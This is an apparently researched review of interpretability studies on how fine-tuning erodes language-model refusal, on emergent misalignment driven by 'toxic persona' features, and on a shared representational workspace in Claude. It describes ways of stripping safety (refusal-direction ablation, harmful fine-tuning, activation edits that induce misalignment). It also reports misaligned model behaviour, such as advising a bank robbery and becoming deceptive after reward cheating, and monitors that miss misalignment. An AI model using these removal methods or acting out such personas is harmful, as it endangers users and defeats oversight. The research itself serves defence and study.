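Wei and colleagues removed most of a model's refusal behavior by deleting fewer than 3% of its weights, so refusal seems to depend on a small part of the model. A random change to billions of weights would almost entirely miss that part. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, February 2026) offers a theory of why fine-tuning affects it.

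They measure sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much a small change to the weights alters the probabilities of the model's answers. Their theorem assumes that refusal is sensitive to changes in only a few directions in the space of weights, and that the first fine-tuning step almost misses those directions. It also assumes that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends the path toward them. If g is the gradient of that loss at the start and H is its matrix of second derivatives, the change in the weights after training for a time t is

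−t g + (t²/2) H g + …

The first term is assumed to have no component in the sensitive directions, but the second term does, so the drift into them grows with t². The damage to refusal grows with the square of the drift, and therefore with t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

The theorem covers only the early part of training, and damage that grows with t⁴ starts slowly. If training overlaps with the sensitive directions from the first step, as in the invented model, the damage grows with t², which is larger at first (at t = 0.1, t² is 0.01 and t⁴ is 0.0001). Springer and colleagues cite cases in which models lost much of their refusal within five training steps, and direct overlap explains those cases at least as well as t⁴ growth does.

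To check the theory, they first estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions did dominate. They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, both by changing all the weights and by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA needs less computing power because it trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights alone. A language model scored the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives the average scores for five of the datasets.

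| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 ordinary instructions with gradients like those of harmful data | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
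| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

For each run, they calculated an overlap score, which measures how much of the weight change lay in the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the score generally separated the more damaging datasets from the less damaging ones, but it failed to do so for the 100 selected instructions. It did not reliably predict damage under LoRA.

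The overlap score supports the idea that damaging changes lie in sensitive directions, but it can't show how the changes come to lie there. Springer and colleagues did not compute the curvature term because it required too much computing power, so the assumption that distinguishes their theory is untested. They also conclude that some loss of safety is unavoidable, but Llama's score barely changed after LoRA training on two of the harmless datasets, going from 1.11 to 1.10.

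### A refusal signal that no longer decides the answer

Guo and colleagues proposed a different account in September 2026. They argue that a fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal. They gave some copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned these copies and the original models on Alpaca. The table shows attack success for the Llama versions.

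| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |

The training method mattered at least as much as the data. Training all the weights of the released model on 100 examples also cut its general-knowledge score from 68.6% to 55.0%. LoRA on 100 examples left that score at 68.2% and didn't raise attack success. A customer who fine-tunes lightly may keep most of a model's refusals, but LoRA's protection was largely gone by 5,000 examples.

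Guo and colleagues looked for the refusal signal with the logit lens, a technique that decodes the activation after each layer as if it came from the model's last layer. They compared the scores of words that open refusals and words that open compliant answers. In the safe model, the refusal words began to score higher in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal words' scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliant words' scores rose earlier and higher.

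The researchers also copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the refusal words' lead. This is weak evidence that the final layer is responsible, because a model computes its next word directly from that activation, so copying it would carry over almost any difference between the models, wherever the difference arose. Copying earlier layers' activations had less effect, which is more informative because it suggests that later computation had changed too.

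Refusal was easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 did so after training on 5,000. In the version with 256 safety examples, forcing answers to begin with an apology cut attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% without any retraining. Both results fit the invented model, where the weight that detects harm survives fine-tuning, but neither rules out other explanations. An answer that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal in any model. A fair test of the ten-example result would compare it with how many examples it takes to teach refusal to a model that had never learned it.

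The Fisher measurements are also ambiguous. The sensitivity of refusal to changes in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. But this measure depends on the gradient of the refusal's probability, and that gradient is close to zero when a model is almost certain to refuse. The increase could therefore be a result of losing refusal as well as a cause.

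### Refusal directions during training on ten harmful examples

In May 2026, Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, followed the refusal directions themselves as training went on. They found a four-dimensional refusal cone (a region of directions that all control refusal) in Llama-3.1-8B. They then fine-tuned the model on ten harmful examples and tracked how its activations on harmful requests moved relative to the original cone. This run left the model's weights frozen and trained small edits to its activations. They repeated it with RefusalGuard, their defence, which penalizes edits that move activations within the cone's dimensions:

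total loss = task loss + λ × (squared size of the edit within the cone's dimensions)

| Measure | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of activations with the original cone (cosine) | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Strength of the signal in the cone | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Shift of the cone itself (0 = none) | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Attack success | 7% | 41% | 12% |

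The refusal signal also became more concentrated as the model lost refusal. The strongest of the four coordinates carried 31% of the signal before ordinary training and 53% afterwards.

Many things change steadily during training, so the parallel trends alone don't show that movement in the cone causes the loss of refusal. The effect of the penalty is better evidence. As Asif and Amiri raised the penalty's weight, λ, from 0 to 0.5, attack success fell at every step, from 41% to 7%, which was its level before training. Performance on ordinary tasks fell from 0.781 to 0.749.

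Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found the signal largely intact. The two studies differed in whether the training data were harmful, and the logit lens measures something other than the strength of a signal within a cone. Both accounts may be partly right, because fine-tuning could weaken the signal by a third and also make later layers respond to it less.

A repair method suggests that the original direction can go on working after fine-tuning. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, took a version of Llama-2 7B fine-tuned on medical data and changed weight matrices W in one layer to

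W + α r rᵀ W

where r is the refusal direction of the model before fine-tuning. The edit amplifies whatever the layer already writes along r, so it would do nothing if fine-tuning had stopped the layer from writing there. It cut the success of adversarial suffixes from 31% to 4%. Amplifying the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction in the same layer cut it only to 25%. This medical model still refused plain harmful requests, however, so the experiment concerns weakened resistance to attacks, not a complete loss of refusal.

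### The collapse of a guard model

Guard models are classifiers that screen requests or answers for another model. Hossain and colleagues argue that guard models are especially fragile because they concentrate safety in a few directions. If so, concentration would make a model easier to break by accident as well as by attack. The researchers fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples, using a form of LoRA, and then used keywords to count refusals of 20 harmful prompts.

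| Guard model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Unclassifiable outputs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85% | 0% | 100% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 15% | 75% |

Granite Guardian probably lost far more than its safety training during fine-tuning. Afterward, its outputs were incoherent, and the distance between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts was exactly zero. Keyword counting is also a poor measure for guard models, because their job is to label text rather than decline requests. By this measure, 90% of Llama Guard's outputs were unclassifiable even before fine-tuning.

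A larger test of WildGuard gives clearer evidence of a loss. Fine-tuning raised attack success across four benchmarks from 9.2% to 17.1%, as judged by Llama Guard. The evidence linking this loss to concentration is much weaker. Hossain and colleagues infer the link partly from the share of each model's activation change that fell within its safety directions, which was 77% for Granite Guardian, 65% for WildGuard and 51% for Llama Guard. That share measures where fine-tuning moved the activations, not how concentrated safety was beforehand. The three models also have different designs, so comparing them can't separate the effect of concentration from the effects of their other differences.

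### Concentrated in activations, entangled in weights

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked in five Llama and Qwen models for a separate part of the weights responsible for safety, which developers could shield from fine-tuning, but did not find one. For each model, they subtracted the base weights from the safety-trained weights and took the main directions of the difference as the candidate "safety subspace".

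They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or harmful examples, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay in the candidate subspace. For a given size of change, this part had more effect than a random part. But it increased mathematical ability when the training data was mathematics and harmfulness when the data was harmful, so any training seems to have a large effect in these directions.

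Next they trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the resulting weight change that lay in the subspace. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Removing these directions reduced mathematical ability more than removing random directions did, and it reduced harmfulness no faster. In a third comparison, the weight changes from safety training and from harmful training were never the most similar pair.

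This is compatible with a single refusal direction in activation space. The activation along that direction is one number, but many weights in many layers help to compute it, and those weights also serve other purposes. In the invented model, the weight that fine-tuning damaged handles every instruction, so freezing it would protect refusal but also stop the model from learning to answer harmless requests more readily.

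The same happens with full weight matrices. A training step on an input x changes a matrix by −ηgxᵀ, where η is the step size and g is the gradient at the matrix's output. For a different input x′, the reading along r̂ then changes by

−η (r̂·g)(x·x′)

The last factor is large whenever the two inputs have similar activations, as two English instructions often do. Training on a mathematics problem can therefore shift the refusal reading on a harmful request. Directional ablation avoids this complication by acting on the reading directly, which may be why it can remove refusal so cleanly.

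Ponkshe and colleagues also argue that safety has no distinct place in activations, because harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping regions. But two sets of activations can vary along the same thousand directions and still have different averages along one of them, which is enough for a probe or an ablation to work. Ponkshe and colleagues' result for weights depends on how they chose the subspace. They picked directions by how much safety training changed the weights along them. Wei and colleagues instead picked weights by their effect on refusals, excluded those that mattered for ordinary tasks, and kept much of the model's ability, so safety is only partly entangled with other abilities in the weights.

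Entanglement can also bring refusal back after someone has removed it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) took a model whose refusal direction had been ablated and fine-tuned it on general instructions, about 0.1% of which were paired with refusals. The fine-tuning restored much of the refusal without reversing the edit to the weights. The ablation remained effective after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which gave the model a much sparser signal to refuse.

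### Defences that use the concentration

A developer can strengthen the main directions of safety training before releasing a model, even if those directions affect other abilities too. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, take the weight change from safety training, ΔW, and add an extra helping of its largest components:

new weights = base weights + ΔW + α × (the top k components of ΔW)

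Six components per matrix were enough to reproduce the safety of a Llama-2 7B model that they had safety-trained, so they set k to 6 and α to 1.25. They then fine-tuned the model on five datasets, with and without this treatment, and measured attack success on 100 harmful requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
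| Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| Examples that give the model an obedient new identity | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| Openly harmful examples | 63% | 9% |

The treatment lowered accuracy on the mathematics task by only 0.6 points, but it was less reliable in other models. In a Llama-2 model with about a third as much safety training, it raised attack success on the new-identity examples from 69.3% to 81.3%. In two Mistral models, it reduced attack success after Alpaca training by only three points and gave no protection against mathematics training at a high learning rate. Setting α too high made models produce nonsense.

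The developer applies LoX before release, so it needs no cooperation from the person who fine-tunes the model. RefusalGuard works only if whoever runs the training includes its penalty, but it protected models better when they did. After training on ten harmful examples, attack success in Llama-3.1-8B was 69–75% with LoRA and 1–2% with RefusalGuard, although RefusalGuard lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 76% to 67%. After training on harmless mathematics problems, attack success was 34–39% with LoRA and 3.5–5% with RefusalGuard, which lowered accuracy only from 81.0% to 79.3%. If safety and ability were as entangled as Ponkshe and colleagues suggest, protecting safety should have reduced ability much more. RefusalGuard may do better because it protects directions in activation space that researchers chose for their effect on refusal.

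Hossain and colleagues tested a similar penalty on guard models. It kept Granite Guardian's refusal rate at 75% and reduced the success rate of attacks on WildGuard to 3.6%, below its level before fine-tuning. This method also requires the trainer's cooperation, and the repair by Chhabra and colleagues requires an owner who wants to restore refusal.

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service runs the training itself, so it can impose such a penalty on customers who would never choose it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls the training, so the developer can rely only on protection built in before release. The downloader can also ablate the refusal direction without fine-tuning, and stopping that requires other defences.

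## Experiments on the persona direction behind emergent misalignment

Refusal may be unusual in depending on so few internal signals. Researchers can ask the same questions about emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Unlike a model that has only stopped refusing harmful requests, an emergently misaligned model brings up harm itself in reply to ordinary questions.

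Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that these models gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions unrelated to code, and in 6% on a wider set of 48. When Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the misalignment disappeared.

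Fine-tuning on bad advice also causes emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse also became misaligned, so a loss of refusal doesn't fully explain the effect.

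### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Wang and colleagues suggest that during pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice on any subject. Training the model to give bad medical advice can therefore work by strengthening that character, which then also influences the model's answers to questions about money.

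An invented model shows how this could work. It gives a bad answer when the weight for the question's subject and the weight for a reckless character add up to more than zero. Each subject's weight starts at 0, while the reckless character's weight applies to every subject and starts at −2. Each step of training on bad medical advice adds 1 to both the medical weight and the reckless character's weight. After three steps, medical questions score 3 + 1 = 4 and finance questions, which were not in the training, score 0 + 1 = 1, so the model gives bad answers on both. The security-course framing is consistent with this model, because a careful teacher might also write insecure code, so training with that framing should strengthen the reckless character less.

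Nadaf looked for such a character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model read the same answers after an instruction that described the writer as dangerously reckless and again after one that described the writer as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the instructions described the writer. Nadaf used these differences to build a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects: medicine, finance, sports and code. The subspaces for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.513, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. About 82% of what they shared lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

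The persona may form long before instruction tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits, taken from early in a model's pretraining, could steer the finished chat model. The result was weaker for "evil", the most relevant trait. In Apertus-8B, "evil" directions taken before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the chat model.

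### Features that cause and suppress misalignment

Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice and computed a misalignment direction for each as a difference of averages. Nadaf reports that these directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another in all but four layers. Ablating one model's direction at every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Ablating the same direction in models trained on other data removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment, so a developer might be able to use a direction found in one misaligned model to repair another.

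Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activation rose most after harmful fine-tuning, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The feature also activates strongly on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character, so fine-tuning and prompts may activate some of the same features.

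*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in four open-weight models. Harmful fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 17–35% of the time. Adding a single feature to Gemma 3 27B's activations produced them 62% of the time, so an attacker who can edit activations may do more damage than one who can only supply training data. Only a fifth of the candidate features caused any misalignment, though random features almost never did.

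Subtracting one feature from misaligned versions of Gemma 2 9B reduced their misalignment rate to about 1%. However, the features that best caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably suppress it in models fine-tuned on different subjects, so attackers and developers may need to target different features. Strengthening features that fine-tuning had weakened, such as those for the assistant's identity, worked about as well as subtracting harmful ones.

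### Early warning

The toxic persona feature can reveal a problem before the model's answers do. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. When 5% of the examples were bad, the feature's activation rose substantially while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and at 75% for code. The feature also became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

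In a 2025 Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions that track and control character traits such as evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and hallucination (making things up). They found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector and how much of the trait it then showed. They also proposed measuring training data along the vectors, so that a developer could reject a harmful dataset before using it.

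Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, show a limit of screening training data with persona vectors. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on false statements with no harmful content. For each false fact, one dataset contained instructions to assert it, and another described a world in which it was true. The first caused more misalignment for 11 of 12 facts, apparently because the model still represented the fact as false while asserting it. Persona vectors flagged both datasets as dishonest and prone to hallucination but gave them similar scores. Llama Guard, which reads only the text, flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset. The vectors were therefore better than a text filter at detecting a problem, but a developer couldn't have used them to predict which dataset would cause more misalignment.

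### Prevention and repair

Ordinary training on good data reverses much of the effect. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model misaligned by insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it instead on the same amount of good health advice brought the rate to 0.5%, but after a longer run, that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Similarly, lowering the character weight from 1 to −1 in the invented model fixes its answers about finance, but medical questions still score 2.

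A developer can also steer a model during training. Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering, in which the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait while fine-tuning the model and stops adding it afterwards. Suppose fitting the training data requires a value of 1 on the reckless character, and the model starts at −2. Adding 3 supplies the whole difference, so training doesn't need to change the underlying −2, and the model returns to −2 when the steering stops. If the developer subtracted 2 instead, training would have to raise the underlying value to 3 to compensate, leaving the model more reckless than it would have been without steering.

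Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, observed that reversal when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the misalignment direction. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three runs, while steering along random directions left the rate at or below its usual level. A developer who finds the correct direction but steers with the wrong sign can therefore make the model more misaligned.

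Preventative steering also has side effects on refusal. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models on data that encouraged hallucination, with and without the method. At the highest steering strength, attack success on HarmBench was 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 61.0% without steering, and 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 72.3%. All three models still showed the hallucination trait at least 70% of the time. Training on this data seems to have weakened refusal, and the steering may have prevented some of that. With sycophancy, the method slightly raised attack success in Llama, from 8.2% to 11.9%. Adjusting one trait can therefore strengthen or weaken refusal, and a test of general knowledge wouldn't reveal either change.

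Nadaf instead removed the persona subspace from the activations at three layers throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. Adding the subspace's leading direction to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is strong evidence that the subspace can cause misalignment. However, removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the edit may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character. A developer might want to keep that ability for fiction or for recognizing manipulation.

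Removal worked much less well once the model was already misaligned. Ablating the subspace while the model wrote its answers eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf also tried to edit the subspace out of the weights, much as abliteration removes refusal. The edited model became misaligned again at the same dose of the persona direction as before, and about 97% of the direction had re-formed inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear. This suggests that refusal is easier to delete from a model's weights than a bad character. But these weight edits all used the same method to translate the subspace into weights, and Nadaf scored them by the probabilities of prepared answers, without judging any new ones.

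### One lever or several

Soligo and colleagues found similar directions across their models, but Nadaf points out that all of these were low-rank fine-tunes of one released model. The similarity shows that training on different harmful data can change the same model in similar ways, but not that unrelated models share a persona direction.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, also found a bottleneck in the model's components, again among models fine-tuned from the same base model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on three kinds of bad advice and ranked 368 attention heads in each version by how much they contributed to its misalignment direction. Three heads appeared in the top five of all three versions. They then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's output.

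| Training data | Misaligned answers before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These heads carry much of the effect, though the test used only nine questions and some misalignment remained in every version.

Fine-tuning can also cause misalignment by writing along a different direction from the one researchers read. Soligo and colleagues trained a minimal LoRA adapter that could write along only one direction. By Nadaf's account, that direction was nearly perpendicular to the misalignment direction, with a cosine of 0.04. Removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's output still lowered misalignment from 17% to 13%, and the adapter's effects on later layers aligned more closely with that direction, reaching a cosine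 of 0.42 by layer 40. The later layers seem to convert the adapter's signal into the persona signal. A developer who blocks weight changes along the direction that a monitor reads may therefore miss the changes that cause misalignment. When Nadaf blocked weight updates along the persona subspace, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block.

Drake and Eberstadt found that the directions from different training subjects were less similar than Soligo and colleagues had reported. They corrected for directions in which activations already vary widely, which can make unrelated directions look alike. After the correction, the code and medical directions had a cosine of 0.27, and the other pairs had cosines of 0.03 to 0.12. The cosine between the financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, ablating the medical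 direction cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, but ablating the code direction did not reduce them. Wang and colleagues had also seen signs that several features affect misalignment in GPT-4o. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors.

The training method also matters. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, both by changing all the weights and by using low-rank adapters of different ranks. An adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. They measured how closely the change in the model's average activation aligned with the persona direction.

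| Training method | Misaligned answers | Cosine with the persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter of rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| Adapter of rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| Adapter of rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| All weights | 0.3% | −0.10 |

They suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens an existing character that would write such code. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill separately. If so, a monitor that tracks only the persona direction could miss insecure coding in the fully fine-tuned model, which moved away from that direction while learning to write insecure code.

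Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the model away from the persona direction by nearly as much as the harmful data did, so the negative cosine is not a response to harmful data. Full fine-tuning can still cause emergent misalignment, and with bad medical advice it made about 22% of the same model's answers misaligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) reports that full fine-tuning on insecure code lowered GPT-4.1's alignment score from 93.3 to 41.9 out of 100. The contrast between full fine-tuning and adapters may be limited to this kind of data and this model, since adapters of every rank produced little misalignment in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions.

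### Collapse as a rival explanation

In the persona account, fine-tuning selects a bad character and leaves the model's other characters intact. Costa and Vicente proposed in May 2026 that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to tell characters apart and play them consistently. They call this damage persona-model collapse. They asked models from four families to play 100 characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and to answer 30 questions about morality ten times as each character.

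After training on insecure code, the models chose extreme answers more often. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%, compared with a rise to 48% after training on secure code. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question again in the same role. Their consistency score fell by 75% on average after insecure-code training and by 60% after secure-code training, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning in general.

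Costa and Vicente then measured how many dimensions the differences between 1,000 characters occupied in Qwen3-235B. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts of variation along each independent direction, the effective number of dimensions is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

This measure equals 4 when four directions vary equally and 1 when only one varies. Moving every character the same distance toward malice would leave it unchanged. In the last layer, it fell by 10.5% after insecure-code training, about 7 percentage points more than after secure-code training. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a percentage point, and the comparison uses just one training run of each kind.

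The steering experiments caused misalignment by adding one direction or feature to a model with no harmful training, so misalignment doesn't require collapse. But fine-tuning may do more than shift the model's character. When the original models played toxic characters, they rated care and fairness low, whereas most of the insecure-code models, answering as themselves, rated both high. That is hard to explain if fine-tuning only selected a toxic character. Costa and Vicente accept that a shift in character and collapse can happen together, in which case subtracting the persona direction might stop the harmful answers without restoring the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. They propose fine-tuning on harmful data while training the model to keep its original questionnaire answers. If misalignment still appeared, a shift in character could produce it without collapse.

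## Readings and edits of a shared workspace in Claude

Refusal and the reckless persona each govern one kind of behaviour. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic described a small set of internal representations in Claude that many different tasks share, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Someone with access to such a set could monitor several behaviours at once by reading it, or redirect them by editing it. The researchers found the set by looking for whatever Claude could put into words, whether or not it goes on to do so. They compare it to the hub in global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory in which specialized parts of the brain share information by making it available to all the others.

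### The Jacobian lens

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of words. The logit lens does this too, but it works poorly in earlier layers because later ones change how the model represents things. The Jacobian lens corrects for those changes. If someone nudges the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, the final layer's activations change at that position and at later ones. For small nudges the relationship is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over token positions and 1,000 samples of ordinary text:

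J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over all t′ ≥ t

To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and apply the model's own output step, which rescales the result and uses a matrix W to give every token a score:

scores = W · rescale(J h)

The averaging reduces effects that depend on one context. Suppose a nudge raises the score of "spider" by 2 in each of four contexts, and raises the score of "Tuesday" by 4 in one of them and by 0 in the rest. "Tuesday" ranks higher in that context, but its average increase across all four is 1, compared with 2 for "spider".

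Because the average includes later positions, the list can contain words the model isn't about to say. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers "8", and "spider" appears in the lens at the middle layers. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, reports a similar test on the open-weight model Gemma 3 4B. "Spiders" ranked first at layers 22 to 24 of 34, whereas the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. Anthropic also published invited responses to the paper, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model.

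### A small space with a wide reach

The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary its own vector at each layer. These vectors outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so combinations of them could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space by limiting how many can take part:

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with no a below zero and k usually at most 25

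The J-space is thus a collection of cones, one for each possible choice of k tokens. Wollschläger and colleagues found similar cones for refusal.

To count the active vectors at one position, the researchers added vectors one at a time until the next one improved the match no more than a random vector would. The median count in the middle layers was about 25. Together, these vectors explained at most 10% more of the variance in activations than random vectors did. *J-Space* notes that this doesn't mean the J-space takes up a tenth of the model's dimensions or holds a tenth of its information.

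The rest of the network responds strongly to this small component. When the researchers passed single vectors through the next layer's multilayer perceptron, J-space vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did, while the output directions of ordinary neurons produced about the same size of output as random ones. Some attention heads also specialize in copying J-space content between token positions. When the researchers disabled the most specialized 1%, Claude could name an injected concept only 9% of the time, down from 54%, yet its next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions.

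Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, thought the J-space held fewer than 25 separate ideas, since several words can describe one thing. Later analyses supported them. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at a time, and any single layer held only one or two.

Dehaene and colleagues also asked whether content enters the J-space all at once, as the theory predicts for the brain. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by blending the input vectors for two country names in different proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From about a third of the way through the network, it settled on one country or the other, with a sharp switch between them. If other concepts behave this way, a small push near the switching point could replace one concept with another, while the same push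 elsewhere might have little effect.

### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether Claude uses what the lens reads, the researchers swapped the amounts of two word vectors in its activations and changed nothing else. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Claude's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step, swaps produced the intended new answer in 54% of cases in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

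One swap can redirect several tasks, as when replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language and continent to match. But swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 at double strength. At ordinary strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers, whose words were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap.

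The best evidence of a bottleneck comes from an experiment on unspoken concepts. The researchers computed a direction for each concept by averaging activations, without using the lens, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically held 10–15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the J-space coordinates at their original values, the success rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's influence must have passed through the J-space downstream.

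### Testing whether the workspace does the work

Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer itself, which suggests that Claude computes the answer after reading the concept. This is evidence against another possible explanation for a successful swap, that the vector for "ant" already contains "6" and the J-space only passes on a finished answer.

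In November, He and Wu (2026) published a sharper test in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* They built a language model of 6.9 million parameters whose separate modules can exchange information only through a workspace. One module has information about who holds each object, and another has information about where each person is. Suppose Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The researchers ask where the football is, but replace the first module's message with one from a different scenario, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The answer shows how the second module uses the message.

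| What the second module does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores the message | Room |
| Passes on the other scenario's finished answer | Kitchen |
| Combines "Bill" with its own memory | Hospital |

When the researchers changed the message, the answer was a "hospital"-type answer 97.2% of the time across four trained models and 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% when they left it unchanged. The message affected the answer by changing what the second module looked up. When the researchers restored that module's original memory queries, the original answer returned in all but one case.

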